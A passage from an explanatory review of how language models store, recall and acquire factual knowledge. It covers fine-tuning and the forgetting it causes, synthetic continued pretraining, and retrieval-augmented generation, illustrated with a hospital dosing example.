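To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a person's details from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on a single biography of each person, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the position just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences, such as those giving the birth date and university, rather than to the person, and a question that gives only the person's name does not supply those sentences. When the model had been trained on varied biographies of each person, the classifier could read nearly every detail as soon as the name had appeared.

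In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) use the same distinction to define knowledge. They treat remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" as memorisation, and knowledge as information that a model can use apart from the sentence it came from.

Two other changes to the training data helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. When only some people had varied biographies, accuracy improved for the others too. The model apparently learned from the varied biographies to attach details to names. Real pretraining data includes many people who are described in several ways, so a model trained on it should fail less often on rare facts than the model in the single-biography experiment did. Allen-Zhu and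 Li still advise developers to rewrite rare but important material in several ways before pretraining, and methods for later training use the same idea.

The wording of the question made little difference in WikiProfile. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that reused the article's phrases with more natural versions, and none of 104 statistical tests showed a significant difference. This does not conflict with the biography experiments, which varied the wording of the training text. Most facts in Wikipedia probably appear elsewhere on the web in other words, so the models had the variety they needed. A fact from an obscure technical manual may have appeared in only one wording.

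### Why thinking helps

Thinking can help a model recall a fact, such as where a band played its first concert, even though there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons for this in experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported in *Thinking to Recall*.

One reason thinking helps a model recall facts is that it provides extra computation. Researchers replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original thinking. Although this filler contained no information, it raised accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions to 26.2%, from 20.6% with no thinking. On these questions, longer filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, beyond which accuracy began to decline.

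The other reason is that related facts make the answer more likely. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name with thinking turned off, but with thinking turned on it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the related facts from that text, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with thinking turned off. The model again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king.

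The model produces these related facts itself, so some may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a web search. On the difficult questions, 41% of final answers were correct when all of these facts were true, and 26% when at least one was false. A gap remained when the team compared different attempts at the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't fully explain it.

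Telling a model to think has much less effect than training it to think. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added "think step-by-step" to questions for four models that already think by default, which raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, prompting the larger Gemma 3 models to reason made them more likely to get at least one of eight answers right, but less consistent.

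Ma and Hewitt had more success with further training that rewarded correct answers to trivia questions. The training raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 60.1% to 70.0% on new questions of the same kind. On SimpleQA, a set of much harder factual questions, accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%. The model, which has about 20 billion weights, had probably stored few of those answers, so better recall could help only a little.

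### Beyond Wikipedia

Calderon and Yona, summarising their paper *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (2026) on Google Research's website, suggest that future gains in accuracy may come less from larger models or more data than from better use of what models already store. That is plausible for the facts they tested, but it is a poor guide to specialised knowledge, because those facts came from Wikipedia, which is among the sources that pretraining covers best. They also chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could measure encoding even in small models. Their "rare" facts came from Wikipedia's less-visited pages, which are still public, edited and widely copied.

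Models fail to encode many of the more obscure facts. In the Incompressible Knowledge Probes, Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably identify computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Badhe and colleagues add that general training text contains little about diagnostic workflows, legal procedures and other technical practices. Models probably encode almost nothing from private documents unless the text has leaked.

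How a prompt can help therefore depends on whether the model has stored the fact. In the encoding test, prompting with the opening of an article brought out facts that a bare question did not. A user who knows the subject can do something similar by mentioning related facts, turning on thinking, or asking the question in the other direction. But a user who has the original document can simply put the answer in the prompt.

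If the model has not stored the fact, these techniques rarely help. Thinking led to correct answers for only about 5% to 20% of the facts that models had not encoded, probably through inference or lucky guesses. In the hospital example, a good prompt might help a model recall the published guideline, but thinking will not reveal the hospital's own dose, which someone has to supply in the prompt or through further training.

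## Can the missing knowledge be trained in afterwards?

Developers can add knowledge to a finished model's weights by training it further. In *fine-tuning*, they train it on a smaller, chosen dataset, often made up of questions and answers. In *continued pretraining*, they use ordinary text, such as a hospital's manuals, and the same next-token objective as in the original pretraining. Both methods work poorly unless the training text states each fact in many different ways, and both tend to damage the model's existing knowledge.

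### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this damage in PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it simple factual questions, such as where a town is located. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected 17 answers with each set. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, fine-tuned the model on each set, and tested it on other questions.

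The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

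K is the share of all training examples that are known facts the model has learned to answer in training, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half would score about 40.6%, and one that has learned both halves would score 36.4%.

The loss was greatest for facts the model had known well. When the training set contained only unknown facts and training stopped at the best moment, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had consistently got right before. After 50 passes through the training set, it correctly answered 55.8% of them. A model trained for 50 passes on well-known facts correctly answered 98.4%.

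Stopping training early therefore prevents most of the harm by leaving most of the new facts unlearned. This suits a developer who wants to teach a model a style of answering, but not one who wants to add knowledge.

Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on fictional biographies, then fine-tuned them on biographies of new people. The models' knowledge of the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning, before they had learned much about the new ones. Fine-tuning was difficult partly because the models already made confident guesses about people they had never encountered, and training had to undo those guesses first. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new data, a method called *replay*, helped the models recover later but did not prevent the initial drop.

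The collapse seems to happen in the feed-forward layers, where most researchers think facts are stored. The models' attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, and Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the main effects in a toy network without attention.

### Why old facts suffer

A drop in accuracy after fine-tuning could come from the new facts or from fine-tuning itself. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it already knew before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When they left out the unknown facts as a control, accuracy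 stayed high throughout. Models with seven and eight billion weights showed the same pattern.

The team also tried training only some of the weights, and a method called *self-distillation*:

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | at least 93% | 91% |
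| All weights, no new facts in the data (control) | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. Self-distillation achieved both aims. The researchers trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format, and kept a frozen copy. They then continued training on all the facts with an added penalty:

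loss = prediction loss + λ · KL(copy ‖ model)

The KL term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the copy's, and λ, which was set to 1, determines how much the term counts. With this penalty, accuracy on held-out facts fell only about 2 points from its peak. Penalties on changes to the weights themselves were much less effective and left accuracy between 78% and 84%.

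To find the cause of the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries a set of invented places belonged to. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. A million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, while a million facts about coded places lowered it by at most 4 points.

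The result suggests interference between similar facts. If the model had run out of space, or if fine-tuning had taught it to guess, both sets should have done similar damage. With 10,000 new facts of each kind, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names came closer to real city names in the model's internal representations.

The key-value picture of memory gives a reason for this. In a simplified model, one training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer y for an old subject as follows:

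change in score = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

η is the size of the training step. The vectors k_new and k_old represent the two subjects, and their product is large when they are similar. In the middle term, u_a is the output direction for the new answer, and ū is the average output direction of the model's current predictions. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two places have similar vectors. If the new subject is a random code instead, its vector has little in common with Milan's, so the change in Milan's score is close to zero.

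Specialised knowledge usually resembles something the model already knows. If the same pattern holds for drug doses as for cities, a hospital that trained a model on its own dosing rules would put the model's knowledge of similar drugs most at risk.

### Low-rank adapters

Changing every weight in a large model takes a great deal of memory, so many developers use *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes each large table of weights W and trains a small correction to it, written as the product of two thin tables:

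W′ = W + B · A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a *rank* of 16, A is 16 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 16, so together they contain about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many. The trained pair is called an *adapter*. Developers can store it separately and attach it when they need it, or merge it into W permanently.

LoRA adapters did little to prevent forgetting in tests by Kaplan and colleagues, even though an adapter can change W in only a few directions. Whatever rank they chose, LoRA was among the methods that left accuracy on held-out facts between 78% and 84%.

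### Writing facts one at a time

An organisation's knowledge changes continually, so a practical method would have to add facts repeatedly to the same model. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* using Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights. They trained it on twenty invented facts, one at a time. Such a fact might be "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting on the next.

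The experiment compared two kinds of training data. In the *repeated statement* condition, the model trained on the same sentence in two formats. In the *varied example* condition, it trained on 24 different texts about each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences, and contrasts with ordinary knowledge.

The test questions were new to the model. Some asked it to state the fact, and others required it to use the fact, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The team graded the answers both strictly and leniently. Strict grading required the conclusion the question asked for, here that the vessel would melt, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that only stated the relevant fact.

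When trained on a single fact, models that saw the same statement repeatedly scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. They could often recite the fact but not use it. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Training on the repeated statement for eight times as long did not consistently improve the model's ability to use the fact.

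The difference was much larger after the model had been trained on all twenty facts. Under strict grading, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts when each fact had been presented as a repeated statement, and 46% when each had been presented with varied examples. For a second set of invented facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, independently varying the training data for the first fact and for the later ones. The data for the later facts had a larger effect on accuracy on the first fact than its own training data did. The table gives strict accuracy on questions about the first fact.

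| First fact taught with | Ten later facts taught with repeated statements | Ten later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Training a model carefully on one fact therefore does not protect that fact from careless training later. This may be partly because training 24 times on one sentence changes the weights more than training once on each of 24 different texts. The team did not control for the size of the change.

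Many of the lost facts seem to have left a trace. In 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs, the model failed every question about a fact but still assigned the original statement a higher probability than before training, typically keeping about 69% of the initial increase. A similar share of its wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. This looks more like a failure of recall than of storage, although O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the lost facts could be recovered.

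They also tried to keep the facts apart with a penalty that pushed each new adapter into different directions from the earlier ones. The penalty reduced the overlap, but accuracy on questions that required using the facts was 46.7% with it and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to show a benefit.

The model also lost general ability. Its average score on 100 unrelated items covering mathematics, general knowledge and following format instructions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after training on the twenty facts with varied examples. The team trained on each new fact by itself, without mixing in general text, so the loss may be larger than necessary.

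### The same fact in the prompt

Models use a fact more flexibly when it is in the prompt than when it has been trained in. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, which used lenient grading here, the original model answered 4% of questions correctly without the fact in the prompt and 91% with it. The 91% is not comparable with the 46% above, which comes from strict grading.

A fairer comparison uses only questions that require applying a fact, asked after the model was trained on all twenty facts with varied examples. Under strict grading, the model answered about 46% of these correctly from its weights and 77% when the researchers put the relevant fact back into the prompt. The weights were the same in both tests, so the difference comes from where the model got the fact. Similarly, the reversal curse affects trained facts but not facts in the prompt.

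A likely reason is that attention can combine a fact in the prompt with the question as the model answers. Training only makes particular continuations more likely, and those may never have included a useful conclusion.

Researchers have tried to transfer this flexibility into the weights. In one approach, a "teacher" copy of the model has the fact in its prompt, and a "student" copy without it learns to give the same probabilities. O'Neill and colleagues tried this with the prompts from their varied examples. After twenty writes, strict accuracy on earlier facts was 13% when the student trained on answers written by the teacher, and 27% to 31% when the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied the probabilities. Training directly on the varied examples gave 46%.

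Nie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Domain Knowledge for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with a related method. Their model answers each training question twice, once with relevant passages in the prompt and once without. Training then makes the first answer and the passages more likely, and the second answer less likely. When tested without passages on multiple-choice questions about recent events, a Llama model with eight billion weights improved from 30.2% to 54.9% accuracy, compared with 34.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. The advantage was smaller on medical licensing questions, where the method scored 34.8% and continued pretraining followed by fine-tuning scored 33.3%.

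### Synthetic continued pretraining

Specialised knowledge usually comes in documents, but simply continuing pretraining on a small collection of them achieves little. When Nie and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 18 medical textbooks, its score on the licensing questions rose only from 27.6% to 29.2%. Training on legal texts lowered its score on bar exam questions from 39.3% to 35.0%, although that is a difference of only five questions.

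Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, found modest gains from training on 117 recent news articles and much larger gains when they added rewritten versions of each article. Methods that produced more varied text led to the largest gains.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, developed this idea into a method called EntiGraph. Their collection contained 265 articles and short books, with 1.3 million tokens in total. The method has three steps:

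1. A language model, in this case GPT-4 Turbo, reads a document and lists its important *entities*, such as people, places and concepts.
2. The same model receives the document again with two or three of those entities, and writes a text about how they are related in it. It repeats this for many different pairs and triples.
3. The researchers collect all these texts and continue pretraining the target model on them, mixing in some general web text to limit forgetting.

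From a linear algebra textbook, for instance, EntiGraph might generate one text about how vectors relate to linear spaces and another about how both relate to a particular way of factoring matrices. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of entities, so even a short document can yield a lot of text. EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens from the original 1.3 million, about 350 times as many.

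Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on this text and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents without letting it consult them. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents alone lowered accuracy. Training on repeated rephrasings of the documents helped, but accuracy rose more slowly as the amount of text grew.

Without this extra training, the model scored 60.4% with relevant passages supplied by retrieval. Retrieval added 20.9 points and EntiGraph added 16.7, or about 80% as much. That comparison somewhat overstates how close training comes to retrieval, because a small model makes limited use of the passages it receives. GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the documents and 86.1% with the whole relevant document in its prompt.

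It may seem odd that a model can learn more from text that adds no new information. The explanation that Yang and colleagues propose is that training stores the connections a text states and misses those it only implies. If a book connects A with B on one page and B with C on another, a model trained on the book may not connect A with C. EntiGraph writes a text that does. In their mathematical model of this process, the share of connections that the target model knows after t synthetic texts is roughly:

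share known = p + C · (1 − Σ μ(k) · (1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share that the original documents state directly, and C reflects the further share that follows from chains of stated connections. The sum runs over groups of connections that the synthetic texts reach at different speeds, where μ(k) is the size of group k and a_k is the chance that a new text covers a given connection in it. The curve rises quickly at first, then slows and levels off near p + C. The method cannot teach what does not follow from the documents, however much text it generates. The formula closely fitted the measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens, by which point accuracy had not yet levelled off.

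The target model might be learning what GPT-4 knows instead of what the documents contain, and GPT-4 might be making things up. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the two lead researchers, addresses both concerns. When Llama 3.1 8B, a model about as capable as the one being trained, wrote the texts instead, accuracy was lower, but adding more text raised it at the same rate. To check for invention, the researchers examined 150 random sentences from the GPT-4 texts. About half were subjective interpretations, and the source documents supported 94% of the rest. Roughly one factual sentence in 18 was therefore unsupported, which could matter for a subject such as drug doses.

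### Active Reading

EntiGraph uses the same two prompts for every document. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) instead have the model propose several learning strategies to suit each document, such as putting historical events on a timeline, drawing analogies, or self-quizzing. The model applies each strategy separately to the document and is then trained on the resulting texts.

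The team generated about four billion words this way and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them, with general text making up 10% of the mix. They tested with SimpleWikiQA, which contains 3,449 difficult questions about obscure facts in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench, which contains questions about companies' financial filings.

| Method | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% | 6.0% |
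| Training on the original documents | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Training on paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Training on generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general strategies | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, strategies aimed at the test | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| No further training, correct document in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

On SimpleWikiQA, Active Reading matched the result of giving the right document to the model without that training. A stronger model, Llama with 70 billion weights, scored higher when given the documents, at 90.6%. The Wikipedia pages were also almost certainly in the model's original training data, so Active Reading may have been strengthening faint knowledge as well as adding new facts. On FinanceBench, where many questions require calculation or reasoning, putting the document in the prompt still worked far better than Active Reading.

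Lin and colleagues think Active Reading gave better results than the other training methods because its texts were more varied, repeating one another's phrases less than the generated questions and answers did. Coverage does not explain the advantage, since the generated questions and answers contained the facts needed for the test slightly more often than the Active Reading texts. The smaller model scored 66.3% after training on texts it had written itself, but 62.3% after training on texts written by the more powerful 70-billion-weight model.

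### Larger collections

The SimpleWikiQA documents make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many other articles to the training data, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. The wrong answers were often close to the right ones. For example, when asked who received a particular award in 2010, one model answered "Geoffrey Hinton", who won it in a different year according to the document containing the correct answer.

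Lin and colleagues restored the lost accuracy by making each training step 30 times larger, so that the model learned new material more readily, and by greatly increasing the share of general pretraining text. The documents for the original questions then made up 2.5% of the training data, but the model answered those questions as well as when it had trained on the documents alone. The researchers do not know why general text helps a model learn specific facts. It may restore abilities that the model needs to answer questions, or it may make the weights easier to change.

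They then applied the method to all six million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens. They trained on this text and an equal amount of general text in four passes, for a total of eight trillion tokens, more than half the 15 trillion that developers use to pretrain leading open models. The resulting model, WikiExpert-8B, scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, from which the team had drawn SimpleWikiQA. The model they started from scored 7.3%. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights scored 17.1%, and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion scored 24.9%.

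A model with eight billion weights had thus nearly matched a model more than 80 times its size. It still failed on more than three quarters of the questions, even though its training had covered every Wikipedia article. On the more ordinary trivia in TriviaQA, its score rose only from 64.3% to 68.5%.

### Networks that write the adapter

Fine-tuning finds an adapter by making thousands of small corrections. A *hypernetwork* is a second neural network that takes facts as input and directly outputs a LoRA adapter for the target model, whose own weights stay frozen. Some earlier hypernetworks instead modified the corrections that ordinary training would make, and tended to become unstable after about 1,000 facts.

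Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, trained hypernetworks with 167 million to 2.8 billion weights on facts from Wikidata. Each training example contained a question, one relevant fact and several irrelevant ones. Some questions required linking up to four facts. One might ask for the birthplace of the head of government of Marie Curie's country of citizenship.

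Accuracy improved predictably as the hypernetworks grew, though enlarging the target model helped considerably more. As the target model grew, ordinary fine-tuning improved slightly faster than the hypernetwork on questions similar to those in training, but the hypernetwork improved faster than both LoRA and full fine-tuning on questions about unfamiliar entities and relations.

These comparisons show how quickly each method improves, and a method can improve faster while being less accurate at a given size. Dhankhar and colleagues also worked with short factual statements. A hospital protocol has exceptions and conditions that do not fit into a subject, relation and object, so the method would need testing on whole documents before it could replace the generated texts of EntiGraph or Active Reading.

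### When training is worth the cost

The successful methods state each fact in many different ways, and the larger projects also mix in general text, both of which make training more expensive. At EntiGraph's ratio, a hospital with two million tokens of protocols would have to generate about 700 million tokens and train on them along with enough general text to protect the model's other abilities. It would also have to check the generated text for errors and test whether the finished model still knows related facts. Self-distillation might reduce the damage, but Kaplan and colleagues tested it mainly on short, isolated facts.

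The expense of further training is easiest to justify for a large, stable body of knowledge that many questions draw on, such as a field's standard textbooks, and much harder to justify for a single revised dose. If the hospital changed its rule from 10 to 7 mg/kg, it would need new texts about the rule and another round of training, and the published guideline would still be in the weights as a competing answer. The experiment by O'Neill and colleagues is the closest to this case, because most of its invented facts contradicted what the model had learned. Even with varied examples, the model got more than half the questions about earlier facts wrong after only twenty updates.

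## How does retrieval supply the missing knowledge, and where does it fail?

With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), new knowledge goes into the document collection instead of the weights. If a hospital revises its dosing rule, its staff replace one file, and the next answer can use the new rule without further training. The weak point is the search, which often returns passages on the right subject that do not contain the answer.

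### From documents to prompt

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the documents into *chunks*, often a paragraph or two long. Short chunks let the search point to a specific passage, and several of them fit in a prompt. The software then builds an index of the chunks so that it can search them quickly.

*Keyword search* scores each chunk by the words it shares with the question. The standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones, gives each repetition of a word less weight than the one before, and corrects for the length of the chunk. Keyword search works well for drug names, statute numbers and error codes, but it can't match "how much should I give" with "recommended dose".

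*Embedding search* can. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, typically of about a thousand to four thousand numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The software computes a vector for every chunk in advance and one for the question when it arrives, then multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

score = q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + q₃d₃ + …

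Most systems scale every vector to a length of 1, so the score is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. For example, with vectors of two numbers, a question at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a chunk at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.60 against one at (1, 0). Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the results.

An embedding model processes the question and the chunk separately, which makes the search fast but misses details that a direct comparison would reveal. Some systems therefore add a *reranker*, a model that processes the question and each candidate chunk together and rescores the pair. Reranking a whole collection would be too slow, so the reranker handles only the best candidates from the first search.

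Finally, the software builds the prompt from the top chunks, the question and instructions such as "Answer from these chunks and cite them."

If every stage works for the doctor with the 70 kg patient, the search finds the hospital's revised rule, the reranker puts it near the top, and the model multiplies 7 mg/kg by 70 and answers 490 mg. The table gives one way each stage could fail.

| Stage | Possible error | Consequence |
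|---|---|---|
| Chunking | The drug's name is in a heading, and the line "the dose is now 7 mg/kg" lands in the next chunk | Nothing connects the line to the drug |
| Keyword search | The doctor types the brand name, but the protocol uses the generic name | The chunk gets no credit for the drug's name |
| Embedding search | Last year's protocol has almost the same wording, so its vector is almost the same | The old rule of 10 mg/kg scores as high as the new one |
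| Reranking | The published guideline answers the question in a full sentence, and the hospital's amendment is a terse note | The amendment drops below the cut-off |
| Prompt assembly | The software leaves out file names and dates | The model cannot tell which rule is in force |

In most of these cases the model will probably answer 700 mg, and it may cite a real document in support. Even when the correct passage is in its prompt, the model can still answer incorrectly by misapplying the rule or by following what it learned in training instead.

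### The original formula

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and, during training, retrieved five or ten of them for each question. The language model, BART, had about 400 million weights. It processed each passage separately, and the system combined the results:

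p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) · p(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the retrieved passages. The first factor is the passage's share of the total relevance, which the system calculates from the embedding scores. The second is the probability that the language model gives the answer when its input includes that passage.

Suppose the search returns two passages for the dosing question and gives the hospital's rule a share of 0.7 and the published guideline 0.3. If the model answers "490 mg" with probability 0.9 given the hospital's rule and 0.05 given the guideline, the overall probability of that answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.65.

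With this formula, Lewis and colleagues could train the search and the language model together using only questions and answers. If a passage made the right answer more likely, training raised its score for similar questions, so nobody had to label which passages were relevant. Within the search, they adjusted only the part that turns questions into vectors, because changing the part that turns passages into vectors would have meant recomputing all 21 million of them.

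The system answered 44.5% of the Natural Questions test questions correctly, compared with 34.5% for T5, a model with 11 billion weights and no retrieval. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system was still right 11.8% of the time, so it also drew on knowledge stored in its weights. Replacing embedding search with keyword search lowered accuracy on a development set from 44.0% to 31.8%. But keyword search was slightly better for checking factual claims, perhaps because the claims contained many names.

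Lewis and colleagues also tested whether replacing the documents would update the system's knowledge without changing its weights. They asked the system who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the Wikipedia version and the leaders came from different years, accuracy was 12% or less.

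Current systems usually put all the retrieved passages into one prompt. This lets the model combine facts from several passages or compare their dates, but an irrelevant passage can also affect the whole answer. Developers usually connect a ready-made search system to a ready-made language model without training them together. The search scores determine which passages go into the prompt, and the language model determines how much each one affects the answer.

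### Why look facts up?

A model's weights can store only a limited amount of knowledge, about 2 bits per weight in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (2025), Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues treated a fact as a person's name, an attribute and a value, such as Kim Perial, birthplace, United Kingdom. They proved that a model that answers from its weights alone needs a number of weights at least proportional to the number of facts. A model that can query a database of these facts needs only a fixed number of weights, however many people the database covers.

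The model can stay a fixed size because it doesn't have to store any values. However many people there are, it copies the name and attribute from the question into a query, then copies the result into its answer.

In a talk on the same work, Odonnat, Houliston and colleagues (2026) presented experiments that fit both results. They trained small models on up to about 100,000 facts and looked for the smallest model that recalled at least 95% of them. The necessary size grew in step with the number of facts when models had no access to the database, but with access it stopped growing beyond a certain number of facts. Below that number, models with access still memorised the facts and did badly on databases they had not trained on, while above it they learned the general procedure, which also worked on new databases.

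The team then fine-tuned existing models with 135 million to 8 billion weights. Memorising more facts took many training steps and lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions. Learning to query the database took few steps and left the scores largely intact. Kaplan and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning a model on new facts damaged its knowledge of old ones.

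The result is a strong argument for keeping facts outside the model's weights, but the proof assumes a suitable tool for looking them up. In the experiments, this was a database that returned the exact value for a given name and attribute. A hospital's protocols are not organised that way. Someone would have to turn them into such a database, with entries for exceptions and for patients of different body weights, or the model would have to search ordinary text.

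### The limits of a single vector

Embedding search has a mathematical limit of its own. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how long the vectors must be if some question is to retrieve every possible combination of documents. Let n be the number of documents, k the number that each question should retrieve, and d the number of entries in each vector. The relevant documents must outscore all the others by a margin of at least 2γ. The vectors then need a length of at least:

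d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

There are C(n, k) ways to choose k documents from n, and each combination needs its own question vector. If two questions call for different sets of documents, the first question's vector must score some document well above another, and the second's must do the reverse, so the two vectors have to be at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points on the surface of a sphere can be that far apart, and the limit depends on how many dimensions the sphere has.

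Weller and colleagues set γ to 0.1, which they consider roughly standard in practice. The table gives some of the resulting minimum lengths.

| Documents | 2 relevant | 10 relevant | 100 relevant | 1,000 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10 million | 14 | 61 | 521 | 4,257 |

The longest vectors used in research have about 4,096 entries, and those used to search the whole web usually have fewer than 1,000. The bound therefore rules out some very broad searches. It hardly constrains a typical RAG system, which might retrieve ten chunks from a million and so need vectors with at least 52 entries.

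Vectors need more entries than this minimum. Weller and colleagues dropped the embedding model and adjusted the vectors directly until every pair of documents was retrievable. For 100 documents, they needed vectors of more than 18 entries, where the formula gives a minimum of 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that vectors of 1,024 entries could keep every pair retrievable for up to about 4 million documents, and vectors of 4,096 entries for up to about 250 million. Real embedding models should do worse, because they also have to represent language and cannot train on the test questions.

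To see how much worse, the team built LIMIT, a data set of 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like, with 1,000 questions such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" Each question has two correct documents, drawn from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every pair in that group. The best embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results, while BM25 came close to a perfect score.

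The theorem explains only part of this failure. In a version with only the 46 documents, vectors of 12 entries were enough when the researchers set them directly, yet real models with vectors of up to 4,096 entries found fewer than 60% of the correct documents in their top two results. Training an embedding model on similar questions hardly helped. This suggests that the models' training or design contributes to the failure, as well as the length of their vectors.

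Keyword search has the opposite weakness. When the researchers replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89%, while one leading embedding model's score fell by 39%. These different weaknesses are a good reason to run both kinds of search.

The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them in a single prompt with all 46 documents. A strong reranker can therefore correct many errors of the first search, but only if that search returned the right document among its candidates.

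The theoretical limit is unlikely to affect the doctor's question, which has only one or two relevant documents. It is more likely to affect a pharmacist who asks for every protocol that the hospital revised this year and that applies to patients with kidney disease, because the right answer is an unusual combination of documents whose texts may have little else in common.

### What goes wrong in medicine

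*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) followed medical questions through each stage of a RAG system. In the main part of the study, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from real patients, and half were in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The researchers have since extended the study to newer models.

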